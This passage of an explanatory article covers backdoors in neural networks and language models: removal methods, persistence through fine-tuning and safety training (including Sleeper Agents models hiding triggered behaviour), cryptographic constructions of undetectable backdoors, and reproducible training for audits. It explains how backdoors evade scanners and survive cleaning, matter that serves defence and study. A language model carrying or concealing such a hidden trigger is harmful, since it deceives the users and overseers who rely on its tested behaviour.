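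Liu and colleagues don't claim that their method is final. An attacker might find weights from which fine-tuning leads to another solution that still contains the backdoor. Adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning would make this harder, but with enough noise the client is in effect training from scratch. They also tested only one broad family of networks, the kind common in image recognition.

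The road-sign company still has the 50,000 clean photographs it sent to the trainer. It should use those to clean the weights and keep the other 10,000 to test the result. It should also keep the original weights file, because the cleaned weights will no longer match any commitment the trainer made or any replay of the training run.

### Cleaning language models

Cleaning seems to be harder in language models. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, compared several methods on a model with 8 billion weights. Its backdoors made it comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a random string, imitated Shakespeare or had a certain sentence structure. Without treatment, the attack success rates were 84%, 93% and 78%. Fine-tuning on examples of refusals reduced them to 58%, 88% and 24%. Zeroing half of the weights added in fine-tuning, a different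 kind of pruning from Liu and colleagues', barely helped. One specialised method reduced the rate for the random string to 8%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10.

Their own method adds a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. This mostly removes the unknown backdoor too, apparently because both make similar changes inside the network. The three rates fell to between 1% and 7%, with no loss of helpfulness. But the client has to know what the attacker wants the model to do. Adding and then removing a backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. The team also didn't test the method against attackers who had prepared for it.

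*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar procedure on models that can use tools, for example to send emails or transfer money. The defender knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's goal. In 115 experiments, adding the defender's backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In other cases, the original trigger survived but set off the defender's chosen action, or the original backdoor kept working, partly or fully.

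Training away the defender's backdoor then removed most of the original backdoors that had survived. The original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 35 of the 40 runs for which the team reports it. This is better than Iwahana and colleagues' test with mismatched goals would suggest, possibly because all of Huang and colleagues' backdoors worked in a similar way, with the model first announcing that it had recognised the trigger and then misusing a tool. A real attacker's backdoor might have less in common with the defender's.

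Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger in a model's middle layers even though the model behaved well after cleaning. No test of the model's answers would have revealed these traces. When the researchers installed up to four backdoors together, the first step erased only about 36%, so an attacker may benefit from planting more than one.

### Persistence under later training

Many clients will train a delivered model further for reasons unrelated to security. Wen and colleagues built a model that revealed its confidential instructions when the input was long enough, then fine-tuned it to sort news articles. The attack success rate fell to about 40%. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for one that never had a backdoor, so the client would have had no reason to suspect anything.

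In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) found that common backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning. They also built a backdoor designed to last, which kept more than 99% of its effectiveness. The attacker had no control over the later training and did not know what it would involve. Fine-tuning methods that protect a model's existing skills tended to protect the backdoor as well.

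Safety training does not reliably remove backdoors either. Reese and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which backdoored language models kept their hidden behaviour through several standard kinds of safety training. Training on inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

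### What a clean scan allows a client to say

If Neural Cleanse flags nothing, the road-sign company can report that the scan, with the photographs and settings used, found no unusually small patch for any class. It can also cite the scanner's record on the kinds of backdoor researchers have tried. The model may still have a backdoor, and for some constructions there is a proof that no efficient test could detect it.

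How much a clean scan should reassure the company depends on what the trainer knew. Suppose the company thought there was a 1% chance of a backdoor, and the scanner clears 95% of models without backdoors. If it misses only 2% of backdoored models, a clean scan reduces the chance to about 0.02%. If it misses half, as Neural Cleanse did in Jia and colleagues' most evasive setting, the chance is still about 0.5%.

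A trainer can also download the scanner, run it on each backdoored model and deliver only one that passes. A clean scan then leaves the chance of a backdoor at slightly over 1%, because every backdoored model delivered will pass, but some clean models will still fail. The company can make this harder by keeping its choice of scanners secret, though a careful trainer could try all the public ones first.

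## The proof that some backdoors cannot be found

Every scanner can miss backdoors its designers did not expect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no practical scanner, however well designed, can find all backdoors in every kind of model, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

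In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The trainer keeps a secret key. With the key, it can slightly change any application, for example in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. This change is the trigger, and only somebody with the key knows how to make it. The trainer could then sell this service to applicants.

### What "undetectable" means

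The definition compares two training procedures. The honest one returns a model h. The dishonest one returns a model h̃ and a key, which turns almost any input x into a nearby input x′ that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T,

|P(T flags h̃) − P(T flags h)| is negligible

A test is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with n, the number that sets the security level. The difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², and one over every other power of n.

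If a scanner flags 5% of clean models, it will also flag almost exactly 5% of models with an undetectable backdoor, so the client cannot use a clean result to judge whether a model has such a backdoor.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can find it by sending the model inputs and reading the answers. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can find it even with a full description of the model. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that white-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because a tester with the weights can also run any query. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also define a weaker form of undetectability for clients that see only averages, such as held-out accuracy.

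### A backdoor that checks signatures

In a digital signature scheme, the owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

The dishonest trainer starts with an honest model h and adds a circuit that checks signatures. The combined model reads each input as a message w, one extra bit y and a possible signature σ:

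h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

The trainer uses y to choose the answer and writes the matching signature into unimportant bits of the input. If signatures are n bits long, this changes at most n + 1 bits. For example, a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 brightness values. Writing a 512-bit signature into their lowest bits would change at most 513 of them, each by one level out of 256.

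The backdoored model's answer differs from the honest model's only when the input carries a valid signature. Forging a signature without the key is infeasible, so the client would learn nothing from even a billion test queries. This works for any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

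A client that reads the weights still cannot find a triggered input, but it may find the circuit, so the proof covers only black-box tests. The road-sign company specified its architecture, so it would notice an extra circuit beside the network unless the trainer could fit the circuit into the network's spare capacity. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe signature checks that need only four layers and might look fairly natural inside a large network, but do not prove that an inspector would miss them. A client using a hosted model cannot see the weights, so it cannot look for the circuit.

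"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also shows that further training need not remove a backdoor. The method runs three copies of a network side by side and takes a majority vote. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, so the final answer stays the same. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to how changing it would affect the answer, so it leaves them all unchanged. A client might find this suspicious, since a normal network's weights would change.

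### Tampering only with the random numbers

The white-box construction uses a simple kind of network called random Fourier features. It has one hidden layer, which the trainer fills with random numbers and never trains. For an input x, the answer is

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer draws each entry of the vector gᵢ from a normal distribution and each bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1. The product gᵢ · x multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ.

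A dishonest trainer first picks a secret vector s. It then draws every gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, in which gᵢ · s is always very close to a whole number plus one half. It does the rest of the training honestly, with the client's data and algorithm.

The trainer flips the model's answer for an input x by adding s to x. Suppose that gᵢ · x + bᵢ is 0.1 for one of the features, and that gᵢ · s is 3.5. Before the change, the cosine is cos(2π · 0.1), or about 0.81. Afterwards it is cos(2π · 3.6), or about −0.81. The same happens to every feature, so the whole sum changes sign, whatever output weights the training produced. The theorem assumes that the original sum isn't too close to zero.

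Anyone who knew s could multiply it by each gᵢ and notice all the halves, but to anyone else the vectors look normally distributed. Cryptographers call this pattern "Gaussian pancakes" because the vectors lie in thin, evenly spaced layers that are visible only from the secret direction.

The proof shows that an efficient scanner for this backdoor would also solve the pancake problem. Given a batch of vectors of unknown origin, somebody could use them as the hidden layer, train the output weights on any data and run the scanner. If the scanner could tell backdoored models from clean ones, its result would reveal whether the vectors had the secret layers. The pancake problem is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are high-dimensional grids. The theorem assumes that even a quantum computer cannot solve these lattice problems efficiently. Encryption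 designed to resist quantum computers relies on similar assumptions.

The client can therefore have the weights, the training data and even the random numbers, and still be unable to find the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, simple units common in modern networks. It relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a hidden direction that has few nonzero entries and along which random data vary slightly more than in other directions.

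Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. Anyone who obtains an input both before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get s.

### Why following the algorithm is not enough

In the random-features attack, the trainer can prove that it ran the right algorithm on the right data. A checker who replays the training with the trainer's random numbers would get the same backdoored weights and accept them.

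Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest three remedies. The client can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together. With several servers, each might commit to a number before seeing the others', and the final value would combine them all. One honest server is then enough to make the result random, provided that the others cannot withdraw after learning what it would be.

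The road-sign company's simplest option is to specify the seed and the program that expands it, because a trainer that picked its own seed could try many and keep one that suited its purpose.

These remedies work only if the client and the trainer have agreed on an algorithm. A client that hires the trainer for its expertise and lets it design the training has much less to compare the run with. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave that case to future work.

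*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can use the secret rule for recognising triggers only to label the training examples. The attacker's training run is then itself a method for learning that rule from examples, so a defender with the model's weights and the same number of labelled examples can run the same method and learn the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it in this way.

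Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit this argument. Both the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, but neither did better than chance when the secret was cryptographically hard to learn.

This result offers limited reassurance to a client that has just received a model, because the client has no labelled examples of triggered inputs. It also concerns reconstructing the rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists. But it suggests that hiding a backdoor cryptographically requires control over something other than labels, such as the randomness or the finished weights. A hired trainer controls both unless the client fixes them and somebody checks.

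### Larger networks

The 2022 white-box proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer of random weights. Later work extends them in different ways, each under its own conditions.

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues allow any training method, but assume that even an honest trainer scrambles the finished network before delivery to protect its trade secrets. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. The backdoor is then white-box undetectable, and seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. They call their constructions "purely theoretical", since this kind of obfuscation is far too slow to use. A client can also avoid the problem by refusing scrambled models.

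*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers networks with many layers. The first layer must be a random matrix that compresses the input and stays fixed during training. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. The trainer again tampers only with the random numbers for the first layer.

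This backdoor instead lets the trainer change any input a great deal while barely changing the network's output. In one example, the network gives nearly the same output for a picture of an ankle boot and a heavily altered version of it. An attacker might use this to make a system treat two very different inputs as a match.

Even unlimited computing power would not reliably reveal the tampering. A tester with that much power could find an input change that works like the trainer's, but honestly generated random matrices have such changes too, so finding one is not evidence of tampering. The protection is imperfect at moderate sizes. If the first layer compresses 10,000 input values to 100, the bound on a tester's advantage is about 10 percentage points, ignoring logarithmic factors.

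The following table compares the proofs.

| Construction | Models covered | What the tester can see | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any | Answers only | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer of random cosine features | Everything | Lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
| Random ReLU network | One hidden layer of random ReLUs | Everything | Sparse PCA is hard |
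| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network that honest trainers would also obfuscate | Everything | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and limits on later layers | Everything, with unlimited computing power | None for hiding the backdoor; lattice problems are hard, for the trainer's advantage over others |

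Researchers are also trying to extend these results to the image classifiers people use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 proofs need weights from a known random distribution, so the tester has a clear idea of what a clean model looks like. It aims to adapt the sparse PCA approach to trained classifiers with many layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also targets modern classifiers, though Bogdanov and colleagues describe the evidence for this kind of latent-space construction as experimental. The same paper discusses backdoors for language models that no efficient tester could activate, even with the weights. Those backdoors are not fully white-box undetectable, so an inspector might still see that something is wrong.

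### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A client might be able to make a model safe without knowing whether it has a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, the original and triggered inputs get nearly the same average. But the client has to guess how large the attacker's change will be, and a trainer that knows the noise level can plan a larger change. More noise also makes the model less accurate.

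Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out another weakness of averaging a model's answers to nearby inputs. An attacker who wants a wrong answer for one input can corrupt the answers for every input near it, so the average is wrong too. Their method instead queries the model on inputs elsewhere. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

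Suppose a model estimates house prices from 100 measurements, and the true price is close to a linear function of them. To get a safe estimate for one house, the client picks two other points on a straight line through that house's measurements, chosen so that each point, taken alone, is a random draw from the ordinary inputs. If the model is badly wrong on only 1% of ordinary inputs, its estimates at both points are good at least 98% of the time. The client extends the line between these two estimates to estimate the price of the original house. It repeats this with other points and takes the median.

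The model cannot single out the house the attacker cares about, because the client never enters that house into it. But extending the line magnifies small errors. With 100 measurements, an estimate within $1,000 requires a model that is usually accurate to within 50 cents. The client might do better to fit its own linear model, which would need only somewhat more than 100 examples if the data are clean.

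Learning a curved relationship from scratch takes more data, but the errors also grow much faster. A polynomial of degree 3 in 100 measurements can have 176,851 coefficients. Ignoring constant factors, the bound on error growth is then (100 · 3²)³, or about 729 million.

Another of their methods produces a whole clean model for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. It uses the suspect model only to find which combinations of inputs matter, then uses clean data to measure each combination's effect. Any sufficiently accurate suspect model leads to essentially the same clean one, so the attacker's choices don't affect the result.

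These guarantees don't require trust in the trainer. The client can check the model's average accuracy with a held-out test. The proofs also assume that the inputs are spread evenly over their possible values and that the correct answers nearly follow a simple formula. Photographs of road signs meet neither condition. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind that uses only a model's answers can beat learning from scratch for every type of data.

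### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task, which is to decide whether one particular input is a trigger. They describe it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original model f.
2. Chance picks the trigger x\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a model f\* that gives a different answer from f on x\*, but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
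4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, and must say which.

A defender with unlimited computing power can run the model on random inputs, learn from the outputs what the output for the suspicious input should be, and compare that with the model's actual output. This works because a rare backdoor is unlikely to affect any of the outputs the defender learns from. A rarer trigger therefore makes this defence easier, although it makes a held-out test less useful.

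The best possible success rate is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d · ε))

where d is the VC dimension, the measure of a model class's flexibility that also appears in PAC verification, and Θ hides a constant factor. If d were 23 million, the number of weights in ResNet-50, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one in 23 million ordinary inputs for the defender to do well.

With realistic computing power, defence is possible for every class of models that an algorithm can learn efficiently. For decision trees of reasonable size with evenly spread inputs, defence takes no longer than running the tree once. But Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defence is impossible for general circuits of reasonable size, under assumptions that include the existence of indistinguishability obfuscation.

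Christiano and colleagues' positive results depend on the trigger being chosen at random. In the road-sign case, the attacker chooses the sticker, and photographs with that sticker may never appear in the ordinary distribution. The researchers say that an attacker with this freedom could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor.

### How much this matters for ordinary networks

None of the proofs shows that somebody could hide an undetectable backdoor in the road-sign company's network under the conditions of its order. The company specified the architecture, and training changes all the network's layers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in the random starting weights could survive full training without becoming detectable. The signature backdoor also requires exact control of some input bits, which a bank applicant has when typing a number. Somebody with a sticker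 cannot set the lowest bits of a photograph taken by a passing car. Error-correcting codes can make the signature more tolerant of changes, though probably not of a different camera angle.

The random-features backdoor may also give its owner less power than it seems to. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues argue that it needs much smaller changes to an input than natural adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool even an honestly trained model. But Bogdanov and colleagues report that somebody without the key can efficiently do better than the key's owner. The client still couldn't detect the trainer's tampering, but the tampering might add little to the risk the client already faced.

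The proofs also describe what happens as n grows, so they don't by themselves establish how hard detection is for a network of a particular size. They show only that some backdoors are undetectable, so scanners could still catch many others.

Even so, the results rule out a scanner that could certify any model as clean. They also rule out an efficient test that could certify any network as free of adversarial examples, since a backdoored network can be indistinguishable from a robust one. A client that wants more assurance has to look at how the trainer produced the weights. The road-sign company can specify the random numbers in its order, but a checker can enforce this only if two runs that follow the order give the same weights, or nearly the same.

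## Making a training run repeatable on different hardware

The road-sign company could ask a third-party auditor to repeat the training run on the auditor's own computers. Two honest runs will match only if the company's order specifies every choice in advance and the arithmetic gives the same results on both parties' machines, which is the harder condition to meet.

### What the order must fix

| Item | What the order should contain |
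|---|---|
| Examples and labels | A hash of the exact files |
| Starting weights | A hash of the file, or a seed and the program that expands it |
| Network and loss | Runnable code, since one formula can allow several orders of calculation |
| Training settings | Optimiser, learning rate at each step, batch size, number of steps |
| Batch order | A rule that gives the same order on any number of machines |
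| Other random choices | A seed the trainer did not choose, and the exact generator |
| Number format | For example, 32-bit floating point |
| Software | Versions of the framework, mathematical libraries, compiler and driver |
| Hardware | Type and number of processors, unless the software makes these irrelevant |

The same seed can produce different random numbers on different GPUs. Srivastava and colleagues used one seed to generate lists of random integers on several types of GPU. The lists were identical up to a length of 40,960. At 40,961 numbers the oldest GPU produced a different list, and at 69,633 a second type did too, because the software divides long lists among parallel threads. The team solved this by generating long lists in blocks of at most 40,960 numbers. Another solution is a counter-based generator, which calculates the number at position i directly from the seed and i,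 so the result doesn't depend on which thread calculates it.

The batch order can also depend on the hardware. In most training software, each GPU shuffles its own share of the data, so adding a GPU changes the order. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) avoid this by defining one sequence of examples and then dividing it among the GPUs. With eight GPUs, the first GPU gets examples 0, 8, 16 and so on. With 16 GPUs, the examples are divided differently, but each training step still uses the same ones.

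Software versions matter even if nobody changes the training code. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) compared trained language models before and after major updates to NVIDIA's math libraries and found that the values inside the network changed by 1% to 5%.

### Why two honest runs still differ

Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after nearly every operation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it works from left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 is 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 is 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. So (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in the last digit, even when every step is rounded correctly.

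The 32-bit format common in training keeps about seven significant digits, but it has the same problem. Xie, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *RepDL*, give an extreme example:

(0.5 + 10⁹) − 10⁹ = 0, but 0.5 + (10⁹ − 10⁹) = 0.5

Near a billion, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 64 apart, so adding 0.5 to a billion has no effect.

A neural network's computation consists largely of long sums. A GPU splits each sum among many threads and then combines their partial results. GPUs with different numbers of computing units split the sums differently, so they round at different points. Some processors also calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, but NVIDIA's normally keep them.

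Even on the same GPU, repeating a training run may give different results. In some operations, each thread adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, and the order in which threads finish varies between runs. NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility* lists several common training operations that can vary in this way by default, including some used in image networks and language models. Settings that force a fixed order make runs somewhat slower but repeatable on the same hardware. They don't make results match across different types of GPU.

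These differences are tiny at first, but they can grow because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Suppose two runs differ by one part in ten million, and each step enlarges the difference by 0.1%. After 10,000 steps, the difference is about 22,000 times as large, or 0.2%. Real training does not enlarge differences at a steady rate, but *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) describes training as extremely sensitive to changes in single bits.

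Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on three types of GPU with the same software version and seed, and with deterministic settings on. The models' weights still grew further apart as training went on. Such models can have similar overall accuracy but give different answers to particular inputs, because many sets of weights do a task about equally well. Two honest runs of the road-sign order might both score 96% but misread different signs.

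When a training run produces slightly different weights on different hardware, the auditor can't verify it by comparing hashes, because they would not match even if the trainer were honest. The auditor could instead accept weights that are close enough, but a dishonest trainer might then hide its changes within the tolerance.

### Using the same type of processor

The simplest remedy is for the trainer and the auditor to use the same hardware. In *Determinism in Deep Learning*, an NVIDIA talk, Riach (2019) lists what has to match for an exact repeat: the number and architecture of the GPUs, the versions of the driver, libraries and framework, and the way the job is distributed. The two parties don't need the same physical card. Cankaya rented NVIDIA A100s from two marketplaces and got identical outputs from an already trained language model.

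An auditor needs the same type of GPU as the trainer, so the company can't check the run on its own desktop computer. If the trainer uses expensive or unusual chips, the only available auditors may be its direct competitors. A dispute may also arise years later, when the chips are no longer in service.

Software that imitates the trainer's chip could remove this restriction. Cankaya's emulator runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces, bit for bit, the calculations a 4-billion-weight language model performs on several types of NVIDIA GPU. It requires information about the order in which the GPU's software adds numbers. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) lists what an AI company would have to record for such a replay: the type of chip, the exact weights, the way the model is split across chips, the software versions and the number of inputs processed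 together. So far the emulator only reproduces the running of finished models, and nobody has optimised it for speed. To replay a training run, it would also have to reproduce the calculation of corrections to the weights, over thousands of steps.

### Doing the arithmetic in a fixed order

Another approach is to write software that performs the same operations in the same order on every processor. In RepDL, Microsoft's library for this, basic functions such as logarithms must return the exact answer, correctly rounded, and every sum must follow a set order. By default, RepDL adds the numbers one after another.

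Xie and colleagues point out that a network has many separate sums to calculate, so a chip can use its thousands of cores at once without splitting any sum between them. Some layers of ResNet-50 require 802,816 sums for each image, and an A100 has 6,912 cores, so each core can do about 116 whole sums by itself.

RepOps, which Gensyn built as part of its Verde system for settling disputes between trainers, uses the same idea. This is how it multiplies two matrices, A and B, the most common operation in a neural network:

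```
for i = 0 to M-1:            # rows: may run in parallel
    for j = 0 to N-1:        # columns: may run in parallel
        sum = 0
        for k = 0 to K-1:    # must run in this order
            sum = sum + A[i][k] * B[k][j]
        C[i][j] = sum
```

The outer two loops choose an entry of the result, C. The entries don't depend on one another, so the GPU can calculate them in any order. The inner loop adds up the products for one entry, and a change of order could alter the rounding only in that loop. For two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000, there are a million separate sums that the GPU can calculate in parallel, each of 1,000 products.

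Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with PyTorch, a widely used training framework, at 32-bit precision on one GPU.

| Training job | GPU | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million weights) | T4, 16 GB | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | T4, 16 GB | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights, fine-tuning only | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

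On the 40 GB A100, a job that normally takes ten hours would take 16.7 hours with the smaller Llama model and 41.2 hours with DistilBERT. DistilBERT slows down more because its smaller matrices provide fewer separate sums to keep the GPU busy, and because it uses some operations that the team had not tried to speed up. Xie and colleagues say only that RepDL may reduce speed "mildly", and Microsoft's *RepDL* page describes the project as academic and not for production use.

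The two libraries may produce different weights because RepDL lets processors combine a multiplication and an addition and round only once, whereas RepOps now forbids this on every processor. When the company orders a training run, it therefore has to name the library as well as require a fixed order of operations.

### Logging the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues let each GPU add numbers in its own order, then remove the resulting differences. They compute at a higher precision than the client asked for, then round. If the GPUs' results differ only in the extra digits, rounding should make them equal.

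Rounding to a lower precision usually removes the small differences caused by adding numbers in a different order, but not when a result falls near the halfway point between two permitted values. For example, adding 10.02, 0.2 and roughly 13.162813 in 32-bit precision gives about 23.3828144 or 23.3828125, depending on the order. Both totals are close to halfway between two neighbouring 16-bit numbers, 23.375 and 23.390625. Rounding to 16 bits moves the first total up and the second down, which makes the difference between them 8,192 times as large.

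The solution is for the trainer to keep a log of how it rounded:

1. The trainer computes in 64-bit precision, although the client wants 32-bit weights.
2. After each layer's calculation, the trainer rounds every result to the nearest 32-bit number. It does this both when the network produces its answers and when the trainer works out the corrections to the weights.
3. For each result, the trainer writes "up", "down" or "ignore" in the log.
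4. The auditor runs the same job in 64-bit precision on its own GPU. If it rounds a result in the opposite direction to the one in the log, it switches to the trainer's choice.
5. Both parties hash their weights at agreed intervals and compare the hashes.

The log needs an "ignore" entry, as an example with rounding to whole numbers shows. If the trainer gets 2.4999 and the auditor gets 2.5001, they round to 2 and 3. The trainer logs "down", so the auditor changes its 3 to a 2. But if the trainer gets 3.0001 and the auditor gets 2.9999, both round to 3. The trainer rounded down, and an auditor who copied that would get 2. The trainer therefore logs "ignore" whenever its unrounded result is close to the rounded value. The team sets the threshold for "close" separately for each type of layer, at no less than a quarter of the gap between neighbouring values.

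The method works only if two GPUs' 64-bit results never differ by more than a fraction of the gap between adjacent 32-bit numbers. Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees this. The margin is large because that gap is about 537 million times the gap between adjacent 64-bit numbers, but a calculation in which large numbers cancel out can lose many digits of precision at once.

In the tests, the team trained ResNet-50 from scratch on 50,000 small photographs and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, on Shakespeare. The auditor's weights matched the trainer's exactly for every pairing of the NVIDIA A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti GPUs. When the auditor rounded without the log, the runs diverged.

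Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as it did without rounding and logging, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. These ratios may not include all of the slowdown from 64-bit arithmetic, which the team lists as a separate limitation. The log took up 18 to 20 MB per step for GPT-2 and 91 to 96 MB for ResNet-50, after the team packed five entries into each byte and compressed the file. If the road-sign company's job produced 96 MB per step, the log for its 100,000 steps would take up 9.6 terabytes, compared with nearly 28 gigabytes for all 100 checkpoints.

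The auditor needs almost none of the log. It made only about 25 corrections per step for ResNet-50 and 21 for GPT-2, but the trainer can't tell in advance which entries the auditor will need.

### A trainer who manipulates the log

The auditor follows the trainer's rounding choices, so a dishonest trainer might choose them for its own benefit. Srivastava and colleagues consider a trainer that knows which GPU the auditor will use and can identify n results close to the halfway point. The trainer could produce 2ⁿ different models by rounding each of these results up or down, then deliver the model it liked best.

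They argue that this gives the trainer little power, because all of those models come from the client's data and settings, so the trainer can't add an arbitrary backdoor. The models are also very similar. On the team's measure of distance, two models trained on different GPUs had weights 1.1 apart on average, compared with 133.2 for two models trained on the same data in a different order. A client that would accept any data order should therefore have no reason to reject a model because of its rounding.

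This is reassuring about the model's general quality but less so about backdoors, which don't require large changes to the weights. With 25 free choices, a trainer can produce about 34 million versions of a single step, and it can choose again at the next one. Nobody seems to have shown that such tiny changes could steer a model towards a chosen backdoor, and Srivastava and colleagues leave the question to future work.

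The published procedure also has a gap that an auditor should close. The analysis assumes that the auditor copies the trainer's rounding direction only when its own result is close to halfway between two rounded values. But the correction rule compares only the two directions, so an auditor that computed 2.9 would change its rounded value from 3 to 2 if the trainer had logged "down". The auditor should reject any such entry when its own result isn't near the halfway point. It should also count its corrections and investigate if there are far more than usual.

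### Large runs and low precision

The 2025 version of RepOps worked only on a single GPU and at 32-bit precision. Large language models usually train on many GPUs with 16-bit or smaller numbers, which take less memory and run much faster. The GPU units that make this possible follow no common standard for rounding, which is why RepDL doesn't support them yet, according to Xie and colleagues. The rounding log is also a poor fit for such training, because it requires a higher precision than the client wants.

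Gensyn has since extended RepOps. Donaghy and colleagues used it to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs over 29.5 days. Each GPU calculates corrections from its own share of the batch, and the cluster adds these in a fixed pattern. An auditor can replay a step on one device by calculating each GPU's share in turn and adding the results in the same pattern. The device can be an NVIDIA gaming card, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor.

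For the largest calculations, Gensyn used 8-bit integers. Adding integers gives the same total in any order, provided the total fits in the available space. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) uses this property to get identical outputs from a finished language model on the two main families of processor, ARM and x86. But reducing a network's values to 8 bits loses detail. By the end of training, Open-1B's error measure was about 0.2 higher than that of the same design trained with ordinary 16-bit numbers, so it typically gave the correct next word fragment about 18% less probability.

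Low precision can also make training unstable. The usual remedy is stochastic rounding, which rounds values up or down at random. This would prevent an exact replay unless the random numbers came from a counter-based generator. Gensyn instead stabilised the run by recalculating the spacing between the 8-bit values from the weights at every step.

The next table gives the training speeds in word fragments per second.

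| Software | 8 GPUs | 48 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| RepOps, 8-bit | 42,100 | 217,500 |
| RepOps, 8-bit, with a hash of the training state at every step | 40,000 | 169,400 |

Donaghy and colleagues say that reproducibility makes training take about five times as long, but that figure excludes hashing. With hashing, which they used for the real run, Open-1B trained 6.7 times more slowly than it would have with PyTorch on the same 48 GPUs. The gap might be wider on a better cluster, because the slow network between the machines slowed PyTorch more than RepOps.

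These figures look much worse than the 67% for Llama in 2025, mainly because the earlier test compared RepOps with PyTorch at 32-bit precision. A client that would otherwise train a language model at 16-bit precision should expect results closer to the newer figures.

### Whether determinism costs too much

Besides reducing speed, exact replay requires the framework, mathematical libraries, compiler, data loading, network communication and any custom code to be deterministic. One component that adds numbers in a random order is enough to make the replay differ from the original run. Much of this software is closed-source, so its users can't fix it, and an update to any part may break exact replay without warning. To guarantee exact replay for every customer, a cloud provider would have to rebuild much of its software and keep testing it.

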